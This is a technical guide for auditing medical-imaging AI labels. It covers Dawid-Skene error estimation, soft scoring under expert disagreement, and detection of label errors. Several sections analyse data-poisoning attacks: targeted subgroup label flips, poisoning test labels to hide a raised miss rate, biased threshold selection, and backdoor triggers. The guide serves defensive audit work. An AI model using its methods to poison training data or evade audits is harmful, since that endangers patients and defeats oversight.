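With a third reader, you can estimate error rates without knowing the true diagnoses. Three readers can answer yes or no in eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of diseased patients and two error rates for each reader. The usual way to solve for them is the Dawid-Skene method. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) reports that Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

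Suppose three radiologists have independently read the same 1,000 films for pneumothorax. The method alternates between estimating the diagnoses and estimating the readers' errors.

1. Take the majority vote on each film as a provisional diagnosis.
2. Compare each reader with the provisional diagnoses. This gives a confusion matrix for each reader, a table of how often that reader gives each answer when the film is diseased and when it is healthy. Also calculate the share of films that are diseased.
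3. Use those rates to work out the probability of disease on each film.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the provisional diagnoses, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the current estimate is that 20% of films are diseased. Reader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, while readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. On one film, A says "negative" and both B and C say "positive". For a diseased film, the prior share and the probabilities of the three readings multiply to 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0064. For a healthy film, they multiply to 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.1216. The probability of disease is therefore 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.1216), or 5%, whereas a majority vote would have labelled the film positive.

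When the method returns to step 2, it counts this film as 0.05 of a diseased film and 0.95 of a healthy one. This adds 0.95 of a false positive to the counts for B and C, which slightly lowers their estimated specificity. Statisticians call this alternation between steps expectation-maximisation (EM).

Starting from the majority vote matters because the equations have a mirror-image solution, in which every diagnosis is reversed and every reader is usually wrong. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) also starts with confusion matrices that treat every reader as nearly perfect. It adds small constants to the counts at each round so that a reader with few cases doesn't get an error rate of exactly zero. Even so, the procedure can settle on a poor solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* warns that the quality of the result is hard to guarantee. An auditor should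 run the procedure from several starting points and check that the answers match.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of possible diagnoses. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) gives the number as (*JK* + 1)(*K* − 1) for *J* readers and *K* diagnoses. With three dermatologists choosing among 419 conditions, there would be 525,844 unknowns, far too many to estimate from a few thousand cases. Replacing the 419 conditions with three levels of risk would reduce the number to 20.

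The method also relies on assumptions that often fail for medical images. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), each reader must behave consistently, and the readers' errors must be independent given the true diagnosis. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that the model does not account for how hard each case is. If a pneumothorax is too small to see, all three radiologists will probably say "negative". With the error rates above, the method would then put the chance of disease at about 0.15%, because it treats the three readings as independent evidence. It would also overestimate the readers' sensitivity, because it would not count their shared misses as errors.

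The hard images in the study by Cino and colleagues included 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, for which the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis. The majority was wrong on all 14, so no method that works only from the dermatologists' answers could have recovered the correct diagnoses. The auditor should therefore include some known-truth cases, where a biopsy or long follow-up has established the diagnosis independently of the disputed labels, and compare the estimated error rates with the real ones.

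Some evidence suggests that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study in which a related probabilistic method did better than majority voting on labels from several radiologists. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted Dawid-Skene to an AI system that examined several views of each microscope slide and named the tissue. Without using any correct labels, the method recovered the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. But tissue types are much less ambiguous than borderline diagnoses.

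Bonagiri and colleagues tested methods for combining labels from simulated annotators, up to 40% of whom were adversarial. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels most accurately, while majority voting became much worse. Their real data were judgements about text, such as chatbot answers and summaries of medical research. The choice of method did not change the ranking of systems where annotators mostly agreed, and it mattered most on a set where only 16.6% of items had unanimous labels. An auditor can therefore use a simple vote on films that readers mostly agree on and save the extra work for findings they often dispute.

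### Compare the ways of combining opinions

The table applies four methods to the film that reader A called negative and readers B and C called positive.

| Method | Result for this film | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Positive | At least three readings per film | The split, and any difference in skill |
| Adjudication | Whatever the readers settle on after discussion | Further expert time on every disputed film | The independent opinions, if the final answer overwrites them |
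| Full distribution | 67% positive | Three or more readings, and measures that accept fractions | Any difference in skill, unless each opinion keeps its reader's identity |
| Dawid-Skene | 5% chance of disease | Many films with overlapping readers | Doubt and errors that all the readers share |

A majority vote is easy to calculate and explain, but as Lionetti and colleagues point out, it gives the same label to a film that 6 of 10 experts call positive and one that all 10 do. If 60% of a large pool of radiologists would call a film positive, a random panel of three will still vote "negative" about 35% of the time, compared with about 3% if 90% would call it positive. An auditor who convenes a new panel should therefore expect many borderline labels to flip, even if nobody has tampered with them.

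Panels give more repeatable answers than individuals, but they still often disagree. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports that two separate panels of three dermatologists assessed the same 620 cases and agreed on the leading diagnosis 71% of the time. Two individual dermatologists, one from each panel, agreed 58% of the time.

In adjudication, readers discuss a disputed case or pass it to another expert. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which adjudication raised consensus among radiologists from 41.8% after the first independent readings to 96.8%. Discussion can correct a slip or reveal something one reader overlooked. But it can't add information to the image, and a radiologist may simply defer to a more confident colleague. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the adjudicator's answer should count as one more opinion,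 since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. *Zones of (un)certainty*, a study of how medical annotators reach agreement, describes their work as costly, slow and negotiated.

An auditor who receives only adjudicated labels can't measure how much experts ordinarily disagree, because the 96.8% is their agreement after discussion. Adjudicated labels are also unsuitable for Dawid-Skene, which needs each expert's separate reading.

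The remaining option is to keep every opinion and combine them into a probabilistic label, which gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on endometriosis, recommends this when three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and the article notes that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often give conflicting results.

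Doctors often give a ranked list of possibilities instead of a single answer. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) combines these lists using inverse rank normalisation. A doctor's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. If one dermatologist lists eczema then psoriasis, another lists psoriasis then eczema, and a third lists only eczema, then eczema gets 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 and psoriasis gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Dividing by the total of 4 gives a label of 62.5% eczema and 37.5% psoriasis. These shares summarise three people's opinions, not the patient's actual chances of having each condition, and a fourth dermatologist could change them considerably.

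### See how scores change when the labels keep their uncertainty

Probabilistic labels let an auditor test whether a model's reported performance depends on how someone settled the disputed cases. Lionetti and colleagues adapted AUROC for this purpose with a "soft" version that counts a film 6 of 10 radiologists call positive as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Soft scores are usually lower, partly because even a very good model can't fully match radiologists who contradict one another, so a soft AUROC of 0.83 is not comparable with an ordinary one of 0.94.

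The researchers rescored ten models from a public competition on CheXpert. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the model with the best ordinary AUROC fell to sixth place and the fourth-place model rose to first. But the models were nearly tied, and these two had ordinary scores of 0.947 and 0.943 and soft scores of 0.832 and 0.836. For consolidation, the same model led under both measures. Rank changes like the one for cardiomegaly show that small gaps between models may mean little, and they are not evidence that anyone interfered.

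The soft scores also sometimes gave more stable model rankings. Lionetti and colleagues randomly resampled the annotators' opinions 1,000 times and checked how much the rankings changed. Soft AUROC gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AUROC in three of nine tasks. For average precision, which emphasizes how many of the highest-scoring cases are truly positive, the soft version was more stable in eight of nine.

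In their dermatology study, also published as *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the reference standard from the dermatologists' ranked lists, then scored each classifier against all of them. The amount of variation between versions depended on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value, so the team repeated the analysis over a range of settings.

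In one case, six dermatologists mainly suspected either melanoma or a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier's top three suggestions included both, and another's left out melanoma. With a single label, the second classifier would have been either right or wrong, depending on which of the two close candidates came first. Across the plausible versions of the ground truth, that classifier's top three contained the leading diagnosis 70% of the time under one statistical model and 52% under another.

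At a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of all cases had a significantly uncertain leading diagnosis. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the labels, so a drop of 2 points between the developer's test and the audit could come entirely from the choice of labels. When a classifier had to match the dermatologists' top two or three diagnoses instead of only the first, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of classifiers changed.

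Elangovan and colleagues show why an auditor should report clear and disputed cases separately. They compared how well radiologists and general-purpose AI models spotted support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on chest X-rays, using F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Where all five reference radiologists agreed, the other radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the five split three to two, the other radiologists scored 0.72 and the AI models averaged 0.76. An overall average would have hidden most of the difference between the radiologists and the models.

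A change in the mix of cases could also make a model appear to get worse, as it could for human readers. Radiologists in that study were 95% accurate on unanimous films and 63% accurate on three-to-two films. If a hypothetical hospital had only these two kinds of film and the share of split ones rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy would fall from about 92% to 82%, even though the readers were as good as before.

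### What to record

The auditor should ask for the number of readings of each case and every individual answer, not just the final label. Disagreement can't be measured from a single reading. With two readings, the auditor can calculate kappa, but estimating error rates requires at least three. If the budget won't cover three readings of every film, reading a random sample three times will give a better baseline than rereading only the films that someone already found difficult.

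Each answer also needs a code that identifies the reader. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) aimed to compare AI models with individual dermatologists on 318 cases from SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs. Three dermatologists had assessed every case, but the public files merged their diagnoses into one list, so the researchers had to use the order of the confidence scores to guess where one dermatologist's answers ended and the next began. An auditor with such a file couldn't tell whether one unusually strict reader had caused most of the disagreement. Random codes are enough, and Lionetti and colleagues judge that releasing them usually poses little privacy risk.

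The record should show the date of each reading, what the reader could see (the image alone, or also the patient's history), and whether the reader answered before or after any discussion. If labels come from reports, the record should include the original wording and the version of the extraction program. It should also include image quality, so that the auditor can separate disagreement caused by blurred images from disagreement caused by diseases that are difficult to diagnose.

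The auditor should calculate disagreement separately for each finding, site and patient group. An overall rate of 10% could come from 5% at one hospital and 25% at another. But rates from small groups are unreliable. If readers disagree on 20 of 100 films, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. With 400 films and the same rate, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%.

A difference between sites may come from the patients, the scanners or the radiologists. To separate these, the auditor can have radiologists from every site read a shared set of films. If one hospital's radiologists call more of the shared films positive, they have a lower threshold. If all the radiologists rate the shared films similarly but disagree more about the films from one hospital, that hospital probably has harder cases or poorer images. The same test works for patient groups, as long as the shared set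 contains enough films from each group.

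## Work out how much manipulation the disagreement could hide

Suppose later CT scans confirm that 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax on the day of their X-rays, but a training set labels 280 of those X-rays "healthy". Small pneumothoraces are easy to miss, so all 280 wrong labels could be honest mistakes. An auditor who has measured how often readers disagree can calculate how many of these wrong labels an attacker could have added without making the total look unusual.

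### One miss rate, two explanations

Let *a* be the share of true positives that honest readers miss, and let *r* be the share of the remaining positive labels that an attacker changes to "healthy". The observed miss rate, *m*, is then:

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The auditor wants to find *r* and knows that *m* is 0.28, but doesn't know *a*, so the equation can't determine *r*. Rearranging it gives *r* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). Suppose earlier studies put *a* somewhere between 0.15 and 0.30. If *a* is 0.15, *r* is 0.13/0.85, or about 0.15, and the attacker flipped 130 labels. If *a* is 0.28, *r* is zero and there was no attack. Values of *a* above 0.28 don't fit, because an attacker who only removes positive labels can't lower the miss rate. The evidence is therefore consistent with any *r* from 0 to about 0.15.

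More cases of the same kind would not determine *r*. With 1,000 confirmed patients, sampling error means the long-run miss rate could be from about 0.25 to 0.31, so *r* could be as high as 0.19. That upper limit falls to 0.16 with 100,000 patients and would stop at 0.15 with unlimited patients, and the lower limit would still be zero. Better knowledge of *a* helps much more. If the auditor could show that honest readers miss between 24% and 28% of cases, *r* could be at most 0.05.

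Statisticians call this an identification problem. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) describes quantities like *r* as partially identified, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the observable data would only narrow them to a range.

### Random flips and chosen flips

The damage from wrong labels depends heavily on whether someone chose which ones to change. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) begins with the mildest case, random classification noise, in which every label has the same chance *η* of being wrong. A model with a true error rate of *R* will disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of *η* + *R*(1 − 2*η*). With 20% noise, a model that is wrong about 5% of patients disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 15% disagrees with 29%. The better model still disagrees with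 fewer labels, as it does whenever *η* is below one half, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, so detecting it takes more data. The standard guarantee for learning from such labels requires about 2.8 times as many cases at 20% noise as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Honest errors in radiology are rarely spread this evenly across cases, since readers seldom miss a large pneumothorax but often miss a small one. Massart noise is a closer match because it gives each case its own chance of a wrong label, always below one half. An attacker who flips labels only on difficult films could produce a very similar pattern.

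Diochnos also considers an attacker who can change only the labels of cases picked at random. The guarantee for random noise still holds with the same number of cases. The attacker does the most damage by flipping every one of those labels, because any label left alone is one more correct label for the model to learn from.

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip is far more dangerous than one who flips them at random. If one type of film makes up 10% of a dataset, and a program learns the more common label for each type, then flipping just over half of that type's labels will make the program wrong about all of it. The attacker has changed little more than 5% of the labels and caused errors on 10% of patients. Random flips at the same rate would have left the correct label in the majority for every type with enough films. Diochnos proves a version of this for simple mathematical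 functions. Neural networks don't learn one type at a time, so the ratio won't carry over exactly, but an auditor should not treat a low overall rate of wrong labels as reassuring.

If the attacker can replace images as well as labels, two different truths can produce identical data. Suppose 90% of films are clear and 10% belong to one doubtful type, and nobody knows whether the doubtful type shows disease. An attacker who controls one film in eleven always submits a doubtful film with the wrong label. The dataset is then 81.8% clear films, 9.1% doubtful films labelled "disease" and 9.1% doubtful films labelled "healthy". These percentages are the same whichever label is correct, so nobody can work out the correct label from the dataset alone, even a very large one.

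### How many confirmed cases an audit needs

If the auditor has trustworthy labels to compare against, the problem is getting a large enough sample. Suppose a second group of confirmed patients has labels nobody could have altered, and honest readers miss the same known share *a* of patients in both groups. The auditor wants to detect an attack that flipped 10% of the remaining positive labels in the first group.

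If *a* is 0.20, the expected miss rates are *p*₁ = 0.20 in the trusted group and *p*₂ = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28 in the suspect group. Their average, *p̄*, is 0.24. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed positives needed in each group:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, which is the risk of a false alarm when the groups don't really differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the attack if it happened. Putting in the numbers gives (1.184 + 0.505)² / 0.0064, or 446, so the auditor should plan for about 450 in each group.

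| Honest miss rate (*a*) | Share of remaining labels flipped (*r*) | Miss rate in suspect group | Confirmed positives needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 104 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 277 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.280 | 446 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 1,681 |

When honest readers miss only 2% of cases, about 105 confirmed positives per group are enough to detect the same attack. Disagreement therefore means the audit needs more than four times as many confirmed positives. Most of the increase is needed because a miss rate near 0.20 varies more by chance, and the rest because the attacker has fewer correct labels left to flip.

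These counts include only patients with confirmed disease. If 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, finding 450 cases in each group means giving a CT scan or an equally good test to about 9,000 patients per group. An auditor who knew *a* exactly could compare the suspect group with that figure and would need only about 210 confirmed positives in total, but few auditors will know it that well. A significant difference shows only that the two groups' labels differ. If the suspect group contains smaller pneumothoraces, honest readers will miss more of them, which will produce the same result without any manipulation.

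### When the reference standard is also wrong

Most audits can't confirm every patient's condition. They compare the model with an imperfect reference standard, such as a panel of radiologists, and report its apparent sensitivity, the share of reference-positive patients whom the model also calls positive. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for it. In terms of proportions, with *P* for the prevalence of the disease, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, it is:

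apparent sensitivity = [*P* × *Se*(reference) × *Se*(model) + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*(reference)) × (1 − *Sp*(model))] / [*P* × *Se*(reference) + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*(reference))]

Suppose 10% of 10,000 patients have the disease. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so it correctly flags 850 of the 1,000 diseased patients and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would flag 765 of the 850 and 45 of the 450. That is 810 of the 1,300 patients the reference flagged, an apparent sensitivity of 0.62. Most of the apparent misses are healthy patients whom the model classified correctly.

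Suppose someone tampers with the model and its true sensitivity falls to 0.80. It flags 680 of the 850 and still flags 45 of the 450, so its apparent sensitivity is 725/1,300, or 0.56. The true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 6 to 7 points, from a starting figure that already looked poor. By the sample-size formula above, an auditor using this reference standard needs nearly 900 positives per group to detect the fall, compared with about 200 with a perfect reference standard.

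Like the Dawid-Skene method, the calculation assumes that among patients with the same true condition, the model's errors are independent of the reference standard's. Sherwin considers this reasonable if the two work by different mechanisms. A blood test and an X-ray might qualify, but a model and a panel of radiologists reading the same X-ray probably don't.

A model can look better than it is when it shares errors with the reference standard. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared with a reference standard that catches half of all cases. The test's apparent sensitivity is 80% if their errors are independent, but rises to 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients.

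Without the independence assumption, the data from the 10,000 patients put only loose bounds on each model's sensitivity. The untouched model flagged 810 of the 1,300 reference-positive patients. At most 450 of those could be healthy, so at least 360 were diseased, and possibly all 810 were. The model might also have flagged between none and all of the 150 diseased patients the reference standard missed. Its true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.96. For the tampered model, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.28 to 0.88. The two ranges overlap so much that an auditor could not tell from these figures alone which model was worse.

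The range can be much narrower when the reference standard rarely gives false positives. Obradović applied this approach to a widely used rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of people whose PCR test was positive. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. An auditor choosing between two panels of equal overall accuracy might therefore prefer the one with fewer false positives, at least for measuring sensitivity in a disease that few patients have.

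Formulas can also estimate true sensitivity from apparent sensitivity. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, they require independent errors and a reference standard of known accuracy. In an example from Sherwin, an apparent sensitivity of 0.76 is corrected to 0.91 if the reference standard has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, but to 0.85 if it has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. A wrong guess about the radiologists' accuracy could thus hide a 6-point change in the model's sensitivity, or make one appear when nothing has changed.

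### Flipped pneumonia labels in 17 groups

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested how much damage an attacker could do by flipping labels for one group of patients. They used 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had marked for signs of pneumonia, and divided the patients into 17 overlapping groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age.

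For each group in turn, the researchers changed a random 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive labels to "no finding". They did this in both the training set and the validation set, which developers use to monitor training. They did not change any images or the labels of the 5,520 test images. At each rate, they trained a standard network five times on different splits of the data, then measured AUROC, the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of patients classified as healthy who have pneumonia.

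Patients aged 20 or under made up about 6% of the training images. When the researchers flipped 75% of this group's positive labels, its false negative and false omission rates rose significantly, but neither its AUROC nor the model's overall performance changed significantly. The same was true of female patients, who made up 44% of the training images. Attacks on patients aged 40 to 60 were harder to hide, because when this group's AUROC changed significantly, the overall AUROC almost always did too.

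The researchers then scored each group's vulnerability by how steeply the gap between its false negative rate and the overall rate grew as they flipped more labels. The youngest group was the most vulnerable age band, with a score of 3.85, and the 40-to-60 group was the least, with 0.94. The same two groups ranked highest and lowest with two other network designs. There were too few patients over 80 to judge their vulnerability. Female patients scored slightly higher than male patients with the first network but lower with the other two.

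It is also unclear whether small groups are generally more vulnerable. One vulnerability score had a strong negative correlation with group size (−0.87), but the score used in the main analysis had a weak positive correlation (0.34, *p* = 0.18).

The harm also appeared on images from other hospitals. The group aged 60 to 80 scored 2.54 on the original test set, 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC-CXR. Neither outside collection includes children, so the result for the youngest group could not be confirmed on them.

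### Was the attack undetectable?

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues link the word "undetectable" to selectivity, meaning that the attack harms the targeted group without changing the overall results. An auditor who checked only overall performance, or only the group's AUROC, would have missed many of these attacks. But the researchers detected the harm by calculating each group's false negative rate against clean labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, reach a similar conclusion about chest X-ray models that had not been attacked. Which patients a model misses depends on the finding, the patient group and the threshold together, and ranking measures such as AUROC don't show this.

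When Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues flipped 50% of the youngest group's positive labels, the model's false negative rate for that group was still about 4 percentage points below its overall rate. With 75% flipped, it was about 5 points above. At some percentage in between, the two rates must be equal, and an auditor comparing them would see nothing odd. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the group's rate with its rate under an earlier version of the model, if one exists.

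But an attacker would have to flip more than half of the group's positive labels to reach that crossing point, which would be conspicuous. If 20% of the children had pneumonia and an attacker relabelled half of those cases as healthy, one in nine of the children labelled healthy would have pneumonia. A radiologist who reread 50 of those children's films would expect to find five or six cases.

The clean test labels were the auditor's biggest advantage in this experiment, and a real auditor may not have them. If the same people label the training and test sets, an attacker can probably reach both, and could hide the harm by choosing which test labels to flip. For example, suppose 100 children have pneumonia and 40 of them show only faint signs. The attacker labels those 40 healthy in the test set and poisons similar films in the training set. If the model then catches 57 of the 60 clear cases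 but only 4 of the 40 faint ones, its real false negative rate is 39%, but the auditor measures 5% against the poisoned labels. Random flips in the test set would not hide the harm, because the films still labelled positive would be a fair sample of all the positives.

Poisoned labels can also cause harm through the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not dense. They relabelled 30% of patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense, because people could plausibly misjudge those cases. In one test, they did this only to images from one manufacturer's machines, which made up 89% of the collection.

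The researchers then set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10% on the validation set. With clean validation labels, the network still detected 89.8% of the dense breasts in that group, but with biased labels it detected 51.8%. The network had correctly given the wrongly relabelled images high scores, but under the biased labels they counted as false positives, so holding the rate at 10% required a much higher threshold. An auditor should therefore ask which labels the developer used to choose the threshold, and set it again on cases whose true labels are known, if there are enough of them.

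### Evidence that separates an attack from noise

The equation for the miss rate has two unknowns, so the auditor needs a second measurement. The most direct is to have new radiologists read the 1,000 X-rays with confirmed pneumothoraces, mixed with healthy ones so they can't guess the answers. If the new readers miss 20%, sampling error puts *a* between about 0.175 and 0.225. The original labels missed 28%, so the range for *r* is now about 0.07 to 0.13 and no longer includes zero. This works only if the new readers resemble the original ones. A panel of specialists would miss fewer cases than the general radiologists who wrote the original reports, and the difference would look like an attack. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* also recommends that studies without a perfect reference standard collect several expert readings of the same cases, because its correction for unreliable readers depends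 on knowing their kappa.

Rereading also shows which films are clear. If every new reader sees the pneumothorax immediately, the original reader should rarely have missed it, so *a* for these films may be close to 0.02. The auditor can then look for flipped labels among the clear films alone, which takes about 105 confirmed positives per group instead of 450. This will catch an attacker who flips labels at random, but not one who avoids clear films.

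For borderline films, the auditor can check whether the labels lean in one direction. Take 200 films that half of a large pool of readers would call positive. Honest labels should include about 100 positives, and usually between 86 and 114. If an attacker flips 30% of the positive labels, only about 70 remain, which is far too few to be explained by chance. But if the attacker flips 10%, about 90 remain, which is within the range expected by chance. The auditor can't tell what caused an imbalance from known-truth cases alone, since a single strict reader could also have caused it. The auditor would need to know who labelled each film.

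An attacker with access to only one hospital or one patient group has to concentrate the flips there. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 100 confirmed positives, honest readers miss 20% at each, and the attacker flips half of the remaining positive labels at one hospital. The overall miss rate rises only to 24%, well within the range expected of honest readers. But the affected hospital's miss rate is 60%, compared with 20% at the other nine.

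Honest disagreement can also be concentrated in one group, so the auditor should check for this before treating a cluster of wrong labels as evidence of manipulation. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that disagreement among radiologists in CheXpert was not disproportionately high in any of the demographic groups it examined. In a dataset like that, a cluster in one group would need another explanation. Stanley and colleagues list several innocent explanations, including a poor scanner, an inexperienced radiologist at a hospital that serves one population, and labelling software that performs poorly on reports in another language. Searching many groups also produces false alarms. With 17 separate groups and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58% even if no labels were manipulated.

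The auditor should look for clusters in the labels as well as in the model's results, because poisoned labels don't always harm the group they belong to. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a network could not easily tell the groups apart, because the model learned the correct rule from the other group. In the mammogram study, label flips spread over a random third of the images had almost no effect on sensitivity when the validation labels were clean. But a network could always recognise images from the smallest manufacturer's machines, and flips in that group cut its sensitivity from 0.923 to 0.750.

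These comparisons can't show intent, so the auditor also needs provenance records showing who assigned each label, when, and from what evidence, and who changed it later. If new readers contradict 40 labels at one hospital and the log shows that one account changed all 40 from "pneumothorax" to "healthy" in a single evening, carelessness and poor images become unlikely explanations. A faulty software update could still have done it, so the auditor should find out whether a person or a program was using the account. The log is less useful against an annotator who enters a false label the first time, because there is no later change to find. The auditor then has to compare the annotator's labels with other people's readings of the same films.

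## Check the training labels and images for tampering

The vendor of the pneumothorax model retrains it every year on films from many hospitals. There are far too many films for radiologists to reread, but software can rank them by how suspicious they look, so that people only need to check the top of the list. If an attacker changed only the labels, the auditor has to look for labels that don't fit their images. A backdoor planted in the usual way also adds a trigger to some images, and these images may form an odd group within one class. Researchers developed most label checks to find honest mistakes, so the checks catch label poisoning only when a poisoned label looks like a mistake.

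### Compare each label with those of similar images

Before a neural network reaches a diagnosis, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Similar images usually get similar features, so software can find the nearest neighbours of any film, meaning the films whose features are closest to its own. The nearest-neighbour disagreement score for film *i* is the share of its *k* nearest neighbours that have a different label:

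*d*(*i*) = (number of neighbours whose label differs from film *i*'s) / *k*

Suppose *k* is 10 and a film is labelled "healthy". If eight of its neighbours are labelled "pneumothorax", its score is 0.8. A film labelled "pneumothorax" scores 0.1 if nine of its neighbours have the same label. With a cutoff of 0.5, the software flags the first film, because most of its neighbours have a different label, and passes the second.

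The score can take only a few values, so many images can tie. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used 20 neighbours for each of 50,000 everyday photographs, which allowed only 21 possible scores. In one test, 396 photographs tied at the maximum score of 1. The study's software broke ties by position in the dataset. If a medical dataset lists its films by hospital, that rule would send reviewers the first hospital's tied films before those from other hospitals, so an auditor should break ties at random.

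False labels can also be harder to detect when similar images share them. If someone relabels most of the small pneumothoraces at one hospital as healthy, the nearest neighbours of each may be other relabelled films from the same machine, and the relabelled films will all get low scores. Several films of one patient cause the same problem. In capsule endoscopy, where patients swallow a tiny camera, the capsule can stay in one place for minutes and take nearly identical pictures. For this reason, Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026) kept at least 100 frames between the pictures they chose for review in *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*. An auditor of X-rays can exclude the patient's other films from the neighbours and repeat the check using only neighbours from other hospitals.

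A related check compares each film's features with the average features of each class. If a film labelled "healthy" has a similarity of 0.7 to the pneumothorax average and 0.5 to the healthy average, its score is the difference, 0.2. Higher scores are more suspicious. False labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam dropped the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculated the average.

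### Find labels that a model contradicts

Confident learning, a widely used method, uses a model's predictions to find label errors. The software splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so no model scores a film it was trained on. It then sets a threshold for each diagnosis, equal to the average score for that diagnosis among films labelled with it. Suppose films labelled "pneumothorax" get an average pneumothorax score of 0.70. A film labelled "healthy" that scores 0.85 for pneumothorax becomes a suspected error, but one that scores 0.60 does not.

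Confident learning can miss most of the errors in medical images. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images in several small public collections. On chest X-rays, confident learning found 42.3% of the planted errors, and 94.2% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Their own method, ALED, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and flags an image whose features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its labelled class. It found 84.7% of the errors, and 84.1% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. But on a breast imaging collection with only 546 training images, ALED found 7.4% of the errors and confident learning found none. On retinal photographs, ALED found 46.9%, and only about a third of the images it flagged were mislabelled. An auditor therefore can't assume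 that a method that works for one disease will work for another.

Other methods monitor training, often using the loss, a number that is large when the model's output contradicts the label. Networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. In Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, a standard network trained on tissue images with 50% random label noise reached 93.8% accuracy at its best, but only 52.3% in the last rounds of training. A wrong label may therefore stand out by its high loss early in training, but no longer do so once the network has memorised it.

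Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, tested this approach on 10,788 retinal photographs whose labels senior ophthalmologists had reviewed more than three times. They reversed 648 labels, recorded each photograph's loss over eight rounds of training, and used software to sort the photographs into two groups by how the loss changed. The group flagged as suspicious contained 980 photographs, 488 with reversed labels and 492 with correct ones. The method missed the other 160 reversed labels. The missed photographs typically resembled the class on their false label because the image quality was poor, the damage was small, or water spots and reflections looked like disease. An attacker who relabels only doubtful images would mostly create errors of this kind.

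Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, track the model's uncertainty instead, which they measure as entropy. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with a predicted probability of disease *p*, this is:

entropy = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

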